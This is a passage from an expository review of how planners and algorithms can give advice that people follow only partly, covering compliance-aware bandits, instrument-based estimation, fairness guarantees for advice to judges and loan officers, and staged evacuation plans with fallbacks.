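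A fixed penalty is also a crude way to represent annoyance, because the tenth alert of the week probably does more damage than the first and may lead people to ignore the eleventh. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri allow for this by letting compliance depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier recommendations. This is more realistic, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly, so a planner would have to summarise them.

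### Recommending something people are likelier to accept

If people are equally likely to follow any recommendation, the planner recommends the action that leads to the best result, allowing for the chance that they won't follow later advice. This changes if people accept some recommendations more readily than others. In McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's model, a person first chooses a baseline action and then decides whether to switch to the recommended one. The compliance function ψ gives the probability of switching, which can depend on the recommendation, the baseline action and the history.

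For a single decision, let Q(a) be the value of action a and Q(b) the value of what the person would otherwise do. Recommending a is then worth

Q(b) + ψ(a)[Q(a) − Q(b)].

The planner should therefore recommend the action with the highest value when its probability of acceptance is multiplied by its improvement over the baseline. Suppose a household plans to stay in the flood zone, which is worth 0. Driving to a distant city is worth 10, and walking to a local shelter on high ground is worth 7. If 40% of such households would accept the first recommendation and 80% would accept the second, recommending the city is worth 4 on average and recommending the shelter is worth 5.6, so the planner should recommend the shelter.

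A better baseline can reverse this. If the household would otherwise move to an upstairs flat, worth 6, the distant city is better by 4 and the shelter by only 1. At the same acceptance rates, recommending the city gains 1.6 on average and recommending the shelter gains 0.8, so the planner should recommend the city even though most households will reject that advice. Recommending the second-best action makes most sense when people's own plans are very bad.

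For their result, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri assume that moving a recommendation closer to the best one never makes people less likely to accept it. This assumption is odd here because, if it always held, the best action would have both the highest value and the highest acceptance rate, and the planner would never have a reason to recommend anything else. Second-best advice can make sense only when the assumption fails, for example when the best action is also the most expensive or frightening.

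Their formula also goes wrong when more decisions follow, because it values later periods as if people would then act optimally. In the doctor's case, it assumes the right follow-up, so the new drug looks better than the usual one at any compliance level above zero. At 80% compliance, the resulting advice is worth 0.46, less than giving no advice. Valuing later states with the blended equation fixes this. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the same method works when compliance varies by state and action, so a planner can allow for both effects at once.

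As with the four-times-a-day drug, an adviser that recommends the shelter should also consider mentioning the better option.

### Finding where the loss comes from

A planner whose advice falls short of the ideal needs to identify the decisions responsible. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri adapt a known result from reinforcement learning that splits the total loss exactly into a shortfall for each step. The shortfall is the value of acting optimally from that step on, minus the value of taking the person's actual action and acting optimally afterwards. The sum of these shortfalls, averaged over the paths people actually follow, equals the whole gap between the ideal and actual results. Assuming optimal behaviour afterwards is correct here because any later mistake counts at its own step.

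The doctor's problem shows why this is useful. At 90% compliance, the standard plan is worth 0.455, which is 0.095 short of the ideal. The split is:

- 0.005 from the 10% of cases in which the doctor rejects the new drug, losing 0.05 each time
- 0.045 from the 9% in which she prescribes the new drug and then ignores the advice on follow-up, losing 0.5 each time
- 0.045 from the 9% in which she prescribes the usual drug and then follows the advice on follow-up, also losing 0.5 each time.

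Nearly half of the loss comes from a doctor following the algorithm's advice exactly. A campaign to make doctors obey the follow-up advice would reduce the second loss and increase the third. Correcting the bad instruction removes the third loss and raises the result to 0.50.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri applied the split to experiments in which 490 people played a game about driving an electric car. Players chose where to stop and how much to charge, and tried to finish quickly without running out of power. Without advice, they took 1,347 minutes of game time on the shorter route, while the best strategy took 1,124. They charged too much at the first stop (to 38% on average, when 28% was best) and too little at a later one (22% instead of 49%). Mistakes at the start added 40 to 60 minutes, mistakes in the middle added 15 to 25, and mistakes near the destination added almost no time. An adviser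 that can give only a limited amount of advice could therefore stay silent for the last stretch.

The experiments also compared exact instructions, such as how far to charge the battery, with broader guidance, such as charging enough for the next two segments. While players had advice, 82% of decisions under exact instructions were within five minutes of optimal, compared with 51% under broader guidance. The median loss was 18 minutes a round with exact instructions and 67 with broader guidance. When players later faced new traffic patterns without advice, those who had received exact instructions lost 142 minutes, compared with 89 for the others. If people will eventually have to decide without the adviser, it may do better to teach them a rule, even if they make more mistakes while learning it.

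These data don't test the argument for second-best advice, because the broad guidance was both less exact and less closely followed. They also don't measure compliance in the usual sense, since a player who ignored the advice but happened to choose well counted as complying. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri put the overall gap under exact instructions at 223 minutes, the same as with no advice, despite the median loss of 18. Their formula for the most a planner can lose by advising people instead of controlling them gives 256 minutes for exact instructions in this game. That limit isn't useful to the planner, because giving no advice would limit the loss to 223 minutes.

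## Learning how people comply while advising them

The calculations so far assumed that the planner knows how often people comply and what they do when they don't. A real planner has to estimate both, and as the floodgate example showed, it can observe responses only to advice it has given.

### Why followers can't be compared with non-followers

Suppose a planner picks 1,000 people at random from a group of 2,000 and advises them to take a pill. Half of the 2,000 are fit and half are frail. Without the pill, 90% of the fit and 50% of the frail stay well for a year. The pill lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. Of the people advised to take it, 80% of the fit and 20% of the frail do. Nobody else takes it.

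| Group | People | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Advised, took the pill | 500 | 72% |
| Advised, didn't take it | 500 | 58% |
| Everyone advised | 1,000 | 65% |
| Not advised | 1,000 | 70% |

People who followed the advice did 14 points better than people who ignored it, so the harmful pill looks helpful. They did better because most of them were already fit. A larger sample would have the same bias and would only make the planner more confident in the wrong answer.

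### Using the recommendation as an instrument

The planner chose whom to advise at random, so the advised and unadvised groups started out alike, and the advice must have caused the 5-point difference between them. The advice changed what half of the advised group did, so the pill's effect on those people was −5/0.5 = −10 points, which is correct.

Economists call the recommendation an instrument, meaning something that changes what people do and affects the outcome only through what they do. Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, describes this calculation, known as the Wald estimator, and extends it to more than two options. For each recommendation z, the planner records the share of people P(z, x) who end up doing x. If μ(x) is the average outcome when everyone does x, the average outcome after recommendation z is

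g(z) = Σₓ P(z, x) μ(x).

This gives one equation for each recommendation, and the planner solves them for μ. In the example, 65 = 0.5μ(pill) + 0.5μ(no pill) and 70 = μ(no pill), so 60% would stay well if everyone took the pill. The equations hold only if the average difference in outcome between any two options is the same for people who respond differently to advice. If the pill harmed frail people more, the Wald estimate would mostly describe fit people, who make up 80% of the compliers.

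McLaughlin and Sinchaisri use the same idea to estimate the parts of the problem separately. The planner needs some variation in whether it gives advice, and can then work in three steps:

1. It estimates the baseline from what people do when it sends no advice.
2. It estimates the compliance function from how their actions change when it does. If 30% of drivers take the inland road unprompted and 65% take it when told to, half of the 70% who would have gone another way switched.
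3. It estimates the environment, meaning how actions affect outcomes, using the variation in actions that the advice caused.

The planner has to redo only the third step if roadworks later close a lane, and only the second step if it rewords its messages.

The method works badly when advice barely changes what people do. In the pill example, a one-point error in the measured difference between the groups becomes a two-point error in the pill's estimated effect. If only 5% of people had responded to the advice, the same error would become 20 points.

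It also fails if advice affects outcomes in some other way. Suppose being told to take the pill worries people, whether or not they take it, and this lowers the share of the advised group who stay well by 2 points. The difference between the groups grows to 7 points, and the planner wrongly concludes that the pill does 14 points of harm. An evacuation order that frightens people into driving badly would cause a similar error.

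In a crowd, advice to one person also changes the results for others. In the town with two roads, suppose the planner picks 600 of the 1,000 drivers at random, sends them down the back road, and everyone complies. Their trips take 60 minutes and the other drivers' take 40. The advice has cut the average trip from 60 minutes to 52 and made nobody's longer, but comparing the two groups would suggest that it adds 20 minutes to a trip. To measure the advice's full effect, the planner would have to compare whole towns, or whole days, with and without it.

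### Learning which advice works and learning which action works

A planner that learns while giving advice faces a bandit problem. It chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and has to balance trying uncertain options against using the one that looks best. Its regret is how much less total payoff it gets than if it had always chosen the best option.

In *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) compare three ways to learn from each result. The planner can credit the result to the treatment it recommended, credit it to the treatment the patient took, or count it only when the two match. Crediting the recommendation eventually finds the best recommendation, but it can be slow because patients who ignore the advice dilute the results. The other two can be faster, but they can also keep recommending a worse treatment indefinitely. In the pill example, both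 would keep recommending the harmful pill. Even among people who followed the planner's advice, 72% of those who took the pill stayed well, compared with 70% of those who went without.

Their solution is to run all three methods and use a fourth bandit to learn which one to follow. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, two versions of this approach saved 9.2 and 8.9 more lives than random treatment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance. The gain is small, perhaps because most patients in the trial complied. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018), which simulated trials of 20,000 patients from the same data, also predicts little benefit from compliance information when compliance is high.

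The best recommendation isn't always the best treatment. In one of Kallus's examples, five-eighths of patients, the compliers, take whichever of three treatments the planner recommends. The rest take the second treatment when the planner recommends the third, and otherwise take the first. The three treatments are worth 1, −1 and 0 to the compliers, and −4, 0 and −2 to the others. Recommending the third gives the best average result even though it isn't the best treatment for anyone. The compliers would do better on the first, but the others end up taking the second, which is best for them.

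Kallus proves that when the best recommendation and the compliers' best treatment differ, no method can keep regret low on both. The planner therefore has to decide which to learn about. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, points out that the people affected may disagree about this. In one simulation, the best recommendation was worth 0.69 under the existing system, while the best treatment would be worth 0.90 if doctors could assign it directly. Today's patients have reason to want the best recommendation, while future patients may gain more from evidence that justifies changing the system. Similarly, a city that sends messages needs to know which message works best, and if it might also close the coast road, it needs to know what happens when nobody uses the road.

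Della Penna's method for learning about treatments, BRACE, does not name a best treatment when advice changes behaviour too little to support a reliable estimate. In a simulation where this was the case, BRACE abstained while other methods chose the wrong treatment in 10% to 70% of runs, though these percentages are rough because there were only ten runs. The version of BRACE that looks for the best recommendation did worse on an easy problem because of its caution, with a regret of about 167, compared with about 1 for a simple method.

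### Learning over a series of decisions

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, adapt a standard learning method to the blended decision model. Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(x, u), of the value of taking action u in state x, and updates it after each result. Their version also keeps an estimate θ̂ of the compliance level, which is the share of past recommendations that the person followed. After an action earns a reward r and leads to state x′, the update is

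Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α{r + λ[θ̂ maxₐ Q(x′, a) + (1 − θ̂) Q(x′, b)] − Q(x, u)}.

Here α is the learning rate, λ is the discount factor and b is the baseline action in the new state, meaning what the person usually does there. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best action will be taken next, whereas this version assumes that the person takes it with probability θ̂ and otherwise takes b.

Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The planner must already know the baseline, which has to be a single fixed action in each state, and the true compliance level can't change. The planner should also leave out cases where the advice matches the baseline, since the person would do the same thing either way. If 40% of recommendations match the baseline and people follow half of the rest, counting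 every action that matches the advice as compliance would give an estimate of 70% instead of 50%.

In tests on a shop ordering stock and on the machine-repair problem, the method earned more on average than either ordinary Q-learning or the baseline when compliance was 70%. When compliance was below 50%, it did only slightly better than the baseline. The tests used a fixed learning rate of 0.9, which the convergence proof doesn't allow, so they show that the method can work outside the proof's conditions but don't test the proof itself.

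### Predicting which drivers will comply

A single compliance level ignores differences between people. In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead predicted whether each driver would accept each route. They simulated 200 days of drivers' choices on a small grid of roads and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted compliance with about 86% accuracy on data not used in training. They then used an optimiser to choose one route to recommend to each driver, bringing the expected number of cars on each road as close as possible to the system optimum.

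| Method | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 0.0922 |
| Partial compliance, known exactly | 0.0944 |
| Partial compliance, learned | 0.0945 |
| Partial compliance, planner assumes everyone complies | 0.0947 |
| No advice | 0.1631 |

Learning how drivers comply cut travel time by only 0.2% compared with assuming that everyone would comply. Almost all of the benefit came from the coordinated advice itself. Bang and colleagues expect a larger gain on more complex networks with more varied drivers, but they didn't test this.

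They also assume that a driver who rejects a route is equally likely to take any of the others. Ma and colleagues object that the driver's choice matters if some routes are much worse than others. If everyone who rejects the inland road takes the coast road, a planner using this assumption will underestimate the coast road's traffic.

### Protecting people's records

Compliance data can be sensitive. A burglar could use a list of households that ignored an evacuation order to learn which houses were occupied, and the authorities could use it to decide whom to blame. Ma and colleagues' method adds random noise to each person's compliance record before the planner receives it. The planner knows how the noise was generated, so it can correct for the average effect without recovering the individual records.

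Their guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what the planner sees. A number ε measures the limit. Apart from a small allowance for failure, changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

They tested the method on advice to drivers about how hard to accelerate, using 3.2 million synthetic records for each of five recommendations. At the lowest noise level, ε was 15.6 when compliance was 45%, which allows a factor of almost 6 million and so guarantees almost no privacy. At the highest noise level, ε was 0.45, a factor of about 1.6, but the recommendations were noticeably worse. A middle setting, with ε at 1.9, kept most of the accuracy. The test comparing the method with advice that ignored compliance used the lowest noise level, so it doesn't show that the method can beat such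 advice while giving strong privacy. The guarantee also covers only single records, so a driver who contributes hundreds of them gets much less protection.

### When compliance changes

Most of these methods assume that people's willingness to comply stays the same. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri review research that found people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make small errors, even when it forecasts better than humans do. Drivers' compliance also changes as they learn how accurate a system is. If a city orders an evacuation and the storm turns away, fewer people may leave next time, even if the order was sensible given the forecast.

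A running average is slow to reflect a sudden change in how often people follow advice. If people followed 800 of the first 1,000 recommendations and then 50 of the next 100, the average would still be 77%. The last 100 responses alone would give 50%, but an estimate from so few is typically off by about 5 points. A planner that expects sudden changes should give recent responses more weight, even though this makes its estimate noisier.

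Advice can itself reduce later compliance. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model this for health apps. A patient's capacity to engage, x, changes each day according to

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + cdₜ + noise,

where u is 1 if the app makes a recommendation and d is 1 if the patient follows it. The higher x is, the more likely the patient is to comply. The number a measures how long capacity lasts, b is the effect of being asked, and c is the effect of complying, which may be tiring or may build a habit.

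Suppose a is 0.8, each request lowers x by 0.6, complying has no further effect, and the patient would follow half of all requests when x is 0. With the model's standard S-shaped curve and no noise, a patient asked every day ends up following about 5% of requests. A patient asked every other day ends up following 21%, and so takes more than twice as many healthy actions overall.

Pulick and colleagues tested a planner that learns these effects on simulated patients based on a trial to reduce sitting at work. In the worst cases, its regret was two to three times lower than the next-best method's. For some kinds of patient, simpler methods did well enough. The model assumes the app can observe x directly through daily questions, which are themselves a burden.

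Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, consider changes that the planner can't observe. They simulate a machine operator who never carries out small repairs when advised to, and who loses motivation for one period after a major repair. Over 20 periods, a planner that ignored this behavior earned a reward of 0.73 on average, while one that had learned a model of the operator earned 14.47. When the rewards were changed to make repairs less worthwhile, the two planners did about equally well.

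A planner can also raise compliance. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) designs randomized recommendations that use earlier people's results to give later people a reason to comply, even if nobody complies at first. When people comply strategically, a planner may do better to learn what they want than how often they comply. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) takes this approach.

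### Before there are any data

A planner with no data should first check whether an experiment could change its advice. In the doctor's problem, an experiment wouldn't change the advice if earlier studies had already estimated compliance at well below 90%.

Ma and colleagues use a similar idea to rule out options before looking at any records. Given the highest possible rate of non-compliance, the planner can discard any recommendation that would be worse than the best action even under the most favourable pattern of non-compliance. In their driving test, a guarantee that at least 90% of drivers would comply left only one of the five recommendations, so the planner needed no records. With a minimum of 80%, three remained, and with 45%, all five did.

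If an experiment is still worth doing, the planner should design it to limit harm. Pulick and colleagues' guarantee that the planner can learn how a patient responds holds only if the planner sometimes picks at random among its options, including no recommendation. Skipping a reminder to stand up does little harm, but withholding an evacuation order from a random tenth of households in a flood zone could kill people. The city could instead vary the wording of the order, or which of two equally safe roads it recommends. It doesn't need to include every household. With two groups of 200 households, it could estimate the difference in compliance between two messages to within about 5 percentage points.

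People in an experiment should also have some say in its purpose. Della Penna notes that some may not want a planner to improve their results through nudges they can't see or understand, and may prefer it to learn which treatment works so they can decide for themselves. An evacuation experiment also affects people outside it, because a household that leaves late can block the road for its neighbours. The city should therefore get outside approval before the storm season and set a level of delay at which the experiment stops and every household gets the message that has worked best so far.

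## Plans that do no harm at any level of compliance

Learning how people comply takes time, and experimenting to find out can do harm. A planner without a reliable estimate of compliance can instead look for a plan that leaves people no worse off, whichever parts they follow.

A plan meets this standard if none of its measures makes the outcome worse, whichever of the others are in place. Any set of measures that people might carry out can be built up from none by adding one at a time. No addition makes the outcome worse, so the final outcome is at least as good as with no plan. If compliance is random, the expected outcome is an average over such sets, so it is also at least as good as with no plan, even if lapses tend to occur together.

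The hospital's backup generator meets this condition, but the floodgate plan doesn't, and nor does rubella vaccination in places where low coverage does harm.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because it also guarantees that extra compliance never makes things worse. A plan could beat the baseline at every level of compliance and still do worse at 60% compliance than at 40%.

### Checking a plan with three measures

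Suppose the coastal city plans to open a shelter on high ground, run buses to it from the flood zone, and close the coast road to cars because it may flood. A different agency is responsible for each measure, and any agency might fail to act. The planner estimates how many people would still be in danger at landfall under each of the eight possible combinations.

| Measures in place | People in danger |
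|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Shelter | 800 |
| Buses | 1,100 |
| Road closure | 1,300 |
| Shelter and buses | 400 |
| Shelter and road closure | 900 |
| Buses and road closure | 1,400 |
| All three | 200 |

Three combinations are worse than no plan. Sending only the buses leaves people outside a locked building, closing only the road traps people who would have driven out, and doing both without opening the shelter is worse than doing either alone.

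Comparing rows that differ by one measure shows that opening the shelter helps in all four cases, the buses help only once the shelter is open, and closing the road helps only once the other two measures are in place. The planner should therefore tell each agency to act only after confirming the previous step, in the order shelter, buses, road. Listing the measures in that order isn't enough, because the road crew might still act first. With each step confirmed, the number of people in danger falls from 1,000 to 800, then 400, then 200, and the city can stop at any stage without having done harm. In the opposite order, the number would rise to 1,300 and then 1,400 before falling to 200.

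Staging also makes a long plan easier to check. Twenty measures can be adopted in more than a million combinations, but if each measure waits for the one before it, only 21 can occur. But some plans have no safe order. Closing the two floodgates in either order means a stage with only one closed, so the city has to change the plan, for example by getting both owners to commit first.

A plan that reduces the total harm can still make some people worse off. Closing the road last cuts the number in danger from 400 to 200, but some of those 200 may be people who would otherwise have driven out safely. A city has to repeat the check for each neighbourhood before it can promise that none will be worse off.

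### Advice that never makes decisions less fair

Ge and colleagues apply the same standard to fairness. Their main measure is equality of opportunity, under which people who deserve a favourable decision are equally likely to get one, whatever their group.

Suppose that, among people who would repay a loan, a bank's staff approve 60% of one group and 40% of another, a gap of 20 points. An algorithm recommends approving 70% of both, which is fair by itself. But if the staff follow it only for the first group, they approve 70% and 40%, and the gap widens to 30 points. Advice to approve 50% of both groups can't widen the gap. If the staff follow it for only one group, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and if they follow it for both, the gap disappears.

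Ge and colleagues prove that advice is compliance-robust if and only if it meets three conditions:

- For every type of person in the better-treated group, the advice is no more favourable than the human's own decisions.
- For every type of person in the worse-treated group, it is no less favourable.
- The gap between the groups under the advice alone is no bigger than the human's gap.

The first two conditions mean that following any part of the advice can only narrow the gap between the groups or reverse it. The third keeps a reversed gap from exceeding the original one. All three are necessary. For instance, if the advice were harsher than the human on one type of person in the worse-treated group, a human who followed it only for that type would widen the gap.

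The conditions have to hold for each type of applicant because advice that raises a group's average when followed fully can lower it when followed only for some types. Suppose the 40% group contains equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants, and the staff approve 50% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed. Advice to approve 80% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed would raise the group's average to 50% if followed fully. But staff who followed it only for the self-employed would lower the average to 35% and widen the gap between the groups to 25 points.

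To use the theorem, the planner has to know how the human decides alone, but doesn't need to know anything about compliance. This helps because the planner can estimate how the human decides from past decisions, but can't observe compliance until the advice is in use. The estimate can be wrong, so the planner should leave a margin for error. If the staff actually approve 46% of the second group and the planner thinks they approve 40%, advice to approve 42% looks like an improvement but could widen the gap from 14 points to 18.

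The standard is very restrictive when the human is already fair. If the staff approve 50% of both groups, any different advice could open a gap if they followed it for only one group, so the only compliance-robust advice is to carry on as before, even if the staff are approving the wrong people. A planner that allowed a small gap, say five percentage points, could recommend approving 55% of both groups.

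Advice also can't always be fair by itself, compliance-robust and more accurate than the human at the same time. For example, if the staff's 60% and 40% are already the most accurate rates, any advice that treats the groups equally will be less accurate. Ge and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that the advice be fair by itself, which seems right, since applicants experience only the bank's decisions, not the algorithm's recommendations. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a paper for Canadian policymakers, similarly argues that nobody can judge fairness from the model alone.

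### The Virginia judges

Ge and colleagues tested their approach on 22,433 sentencing decisions made in Virginia between 2000 and 2004. They used decisions from before the state introduced its risk score in 2002 to estimate how each judge decided alone, and later decisions to estimate which recommendations each judge followed. They then simulated what 170 judges would have done with different advice. Accuracy here means predicting who would reoffend within three years of release.

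| Advice | Effect on fairness | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The state's actual risk score | Worse for nearly every judge | Worse for nearly every judge |
| Most accurate | Worse for 54% of judges | Much better |
| Fair by itself | Worse for 14%, better on average | Worse for 27%, better on average |
| Compliance-robust | Slightly worse for 2 of the 170 judges | Better for almost every judge |

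The two exceptions probably reflect errors in estimating how those judges decided alone. The judges whose fairness fell most under the other kinds of advice were more likely to follow lenient recommendations when the defendant was white.

The simulation assumes that judges would have followed the new advice in the same kinds of cases where they followed the old advice. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, but the percentages for the other kinds of advice do. The data also record reoffending only for people the courts released, a problem Ge and colleagues set aside.

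### When compliance has a known minimum

A planner that can't estimate compliance exactly may still be confident that it won't fall below some level θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that the plan computed for θ then has the best worst-case result, even if an adversary sets compliance anywhere between θ and 1 in each situation.

The adversary could hold compliance at θ, so no plan can guarantee more than the best plan for θ achieves at that level. In every state, the action this plan recommends is at least as good as the baseline action, because the planner could have recommended the baseline instead. Compliance above θ therefore never hurts, so the adversary can do no better than hold compliance at θ, and the plan guarantees what it achieves there.

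In the doctor's problem, giving no advice is worth 0.500. If her compliance is always at least 92%, the amended plan guarantees about 0.509, while the standard plan could fall to 0.472. If the minimum is 90%, the amended plan and no advice both guarantee 0.500, but the planner should choose the amended plan because it is worth more if compliance is higher.

The theorem doesn't cover the two floodgate owners, but a similar calculation works for them. Suppose each owner complies with probability θ, where θ is at least one half. The worst case is that their lapses coincide as rarely as possible. Both gates then close with probability 2θ − 1, and the plan is worth 4θ − 3. It breaks even at 75% compliance, compared with 67% when the owners act independently. If the planner is sure that each owner is at least 75% likely to comply, it knows the plan will at least break even on average, however the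 owners' decisions are related.

Some people will change only a few of their habits, however good the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this by letting the adversary choose at most k states in which the person complies. The limit weakens the adversary but makes the problem much harder to solve. Without it, the planner can find the worst response one state at a time. But when compliance in one state leaves fewer states available for compliance elsewhere, the planner has to compare whole sets of states. With 50 states and a limit of ten, there are about 10 billion sets of ten.

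Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even evaluating a plan under this limit is NP-hard, and so is approximating its value beyond a certain accuracy. No known method is therefore fast on every large case. The planner can still ignore the limit and quickly compute an estimate that may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic, so a plan that passes without the limit also passes with it.

### Giving people a choice of good options

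Some people reject a recommendation because they prefer an alternative that is almost as good. A planner can allow for this by offering several options and guaranteeing the result whichever ones people pick. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) develops a way to do this for decisions made over time.

Small losses add up, so checking each option separately isn't enough. If a person loses 0.005 of a year in full health with each of ten choices, the total loss is 0.05 of a year. Song and Marrero therefore limit the total loss over every possible sequence of choices, under every plausible version of the planner's model. Finding a version that breaks the limit is NP-hard, so their method uses bounds that are easier to compute, though it may reject some safe options.

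They applied the method to models of US adults with high blood pressure, about 32 million of whom had more than one acceptable treatment. When the allowed loss was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the method could offer a certified choice to 93.6% of them. When it left out uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, its menus met the limit for only 0.2%. Among the certified menus, the worst sequence of choices lost an average of about two and a half days in full health.

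These figures come from models rather than a trial, and the guarantee covers only people who choose from the menu, so it does not protect a patient who stops treatment altogether. It compares each choice with the best treatment, not with the baseline, so a patient whose current treatment is already the best could end up slightly worse off. For most people, a treatment they are willing to take is probably worth the possible loss of a few days over many years.

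### When ignoring advice doesn't restore the baseline

Most of these guarantees assume that people who ignore a recommendation do what they would have done without it, with the same result. That assumption fails when people stop halfway. A household that starts to evacuate before a flood, meets a traffic queue and turns back may be on the road when the water arrives, although it would have been safer leaving promptly or staying upstairs. The planner can check half-finished measures too, but three measures then have 27 combinations instead of eight, because each can be not started, half done or done.

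It also fails when other people's compliance changes the situation. Suppose residents without cars usually get a lift from neighbours at the last minute, and the plan tells those neighbours to leave a day early. The residents without cars have done nothing differently, but they no longer have a lift. A planner that assumes non-compliers fare as they would have without a plan will miss this problem, but it can find it by estimating outcomes for the whole city under each combination of measures.

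Advice can also change the decisions of people who reject it. Suppose the bank's staff follow the 50% recommendation for the first group and ignore it for the second, but the cautious tone of the advice makes them stricter with everyone. If they approve 25% of the second group instead of 40%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25, even though the advice met all three of Ge and colleagues' conditions.

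The model that Ma and colleagues use avoids this assumption, but it needs data on how people respond to each recommendation. A guarantee that holds for every pattern of compliance was supposed to make that data unnecessary. An easier precaution is to check how the plan would affect each group if its members did nothing while everyone else followed it.

### Fallbacks

A plan can also include instructions for what to do when people don't follow it. Suppose the city can see whether each floodgate is closed and can reopen a gate early enough that a wasted closure costs $0.2 million instead of $1 million. If the owners act independently, the plan is then worth 1.4θ² − 0.4θ. Break-even compliance falls from 67% to 29%, and the worst average loss falls from about $333,000 to $29,000. This works only because the city learns in time that an owner hasn't complied and can undo the first step.

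Sometimes the planner only needs to tell people what has changed. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* describes a robot that works out what its human partner could have observed, anticipates when the partner's beliefs will be out of date, and communicates only if the outdated beliefs matter. Similarly, an evacuation planner could tell only the households still heading to a shelter that it is full.

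Stopping points are places where people can safely abandon the plan. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) defines a safe state as one that outside events alone can't turn into a dead end. Its planner limits the number of risky steps in a row, and enters a risky stretch only when it has a sequence of steps that will work whatever happens. The tests covered twelve problems involving an underwater vehicle among ships or a character crossing shrinking platforms. The planner succeeded in all 100 runs of each problem, while one that changed course only when its next step became impossible succeeded in 1 to 98 of the 100, depending on the problem.

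In an evacuation, other people's failures to follow advice can disrupt a plan just as outside events can. A route past several shelters may be better than a faster one with nowhere to stop. But the planner has to know where the shelters are in advance, and they have to be close together. People may also get stuck in a shelter, which is inconvenient but much better than being stuck on a bridge.

Reserve capacity gives a plan room for people who don't do what the planner expects. If a road carries 1,000 cars an hour and the planner schedules exactly 1,000, another 100 cars an hour leaving outside their slots will cause a growing queue. Scheduling 900 leaves room for them, but 10,000 cars then need about eleven hours of departure slots instead of ten.

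Shielding always keeps a safe backup action available. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for robots and self-driving cars. The car checks each action before taking it. If the car could still brake safely to a stop afterwards, it takes the action. Otherwise it brakes immediately, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. The check assumes that nearby human drivers will also brake at least moderately when they need to, so safety isn't guaranteed around drivers who don't.

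In simulations of merging, crossing and turning, the shielded car never hit a simulated human. But the researchers had tuned it on those simulated humans, and it was not completely safe when 18 real people controlled the other car by keyboard. A more cautious planner was somewhat safer with them but took much longer to reach its goal.

Before releasing another district onto the coastal bridge, a city's planner can apply the same check by testing whether everyone on the road would still reach high ground if nobody followed another message. A backup that depends on people obeying a new instruction does little to protect against non-compliance. The backup also has to suit the place. Inala and colleagues gave one version of their car a rule to clear an intersection before stopping, and an evacuation planner would need a similar rule for bridges.

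### The price of robustness

Protecting a plan against non-compliance usually makes it worse when people do comply. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) describes this trade-off for optimisation in general. A robust planner accepts a solution that is less than ideal for the expected data so that it stays workable and close to the best when the data change.

A planner can sacrifice less for safety by ignoring very unlikely combinations of failures. Suppose a plan relies on ten agencies, each of which fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, a plan that can cope with any three failures is sufficient about 98.7% of the time, and probably sacrifices much less than one that can cope with ten. Some mechanisms for groups are similarly guaranteed to tolerate a fixed number of faulty players. The 98.7% figure is unreliable if the failures are not independent, for example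 if one power cut could stop all ten agencies.

Another way to give up less of the possible improvement is to use the baseline only where the planner's predictions are uncertain. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) shows that the standard worst-case method can be too conservative, and proposes mixing a new policy with the baseline according to how accurate the model is in each state. Finding the best mixture is NP-hard, so the paper also develops approximate methods. A city with good traffic data for its inland districts but none for its harbour could give advice only for the inland districts, as long as the two areas don't share a road.

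The city's three measures show when some risk is worth accepting. Suppose each agency independently follows its instruction 90% of the time. Suppose also that waiting to confirm the shelter delays the buses, which leaves 100 more people in danger whenever the buses run, while holding back the road closure has no downside.

| Version of the plan | Average number in danger | Worst case | Chance of doing worse than no plan |
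|---|---|---|---|
| All three instructions at once | 394 | 1,400 | 9.9% |
| Each measure waits for the one before | 431 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Shelter and buses at once, road closure last | 359 | 1,100 | 9% |

The fully staged version never does worse than no plan, but it leaves 72 more people in danger on average than the version that holds back only the road closure. That version has a 9% chance of doing harm, but it would put at most 100 extra people in danger. The city should probably accept this risk, because refusing it would repeat the mistake of the 80% rule for rubella vaccination.

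The strict guarantee makes more sense when the possible harm is catastrophic, or falls on people who would get none of the benefit. It also makes sense when the planner has little idea how much people will comply, though a rough estimate may be enough. In this example, holding back only the road closure beats full staging on average whenever each agency acts more than half the time.

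## Making it worthwhile for people to follow a recommendation

Fallbacks and reserve capacity limit the harm when people ignore a plan, but a planner can also give people a reason to follow it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to do this. It assumes that any planner is limited because people know things the planner doesn't and choose their own actions.

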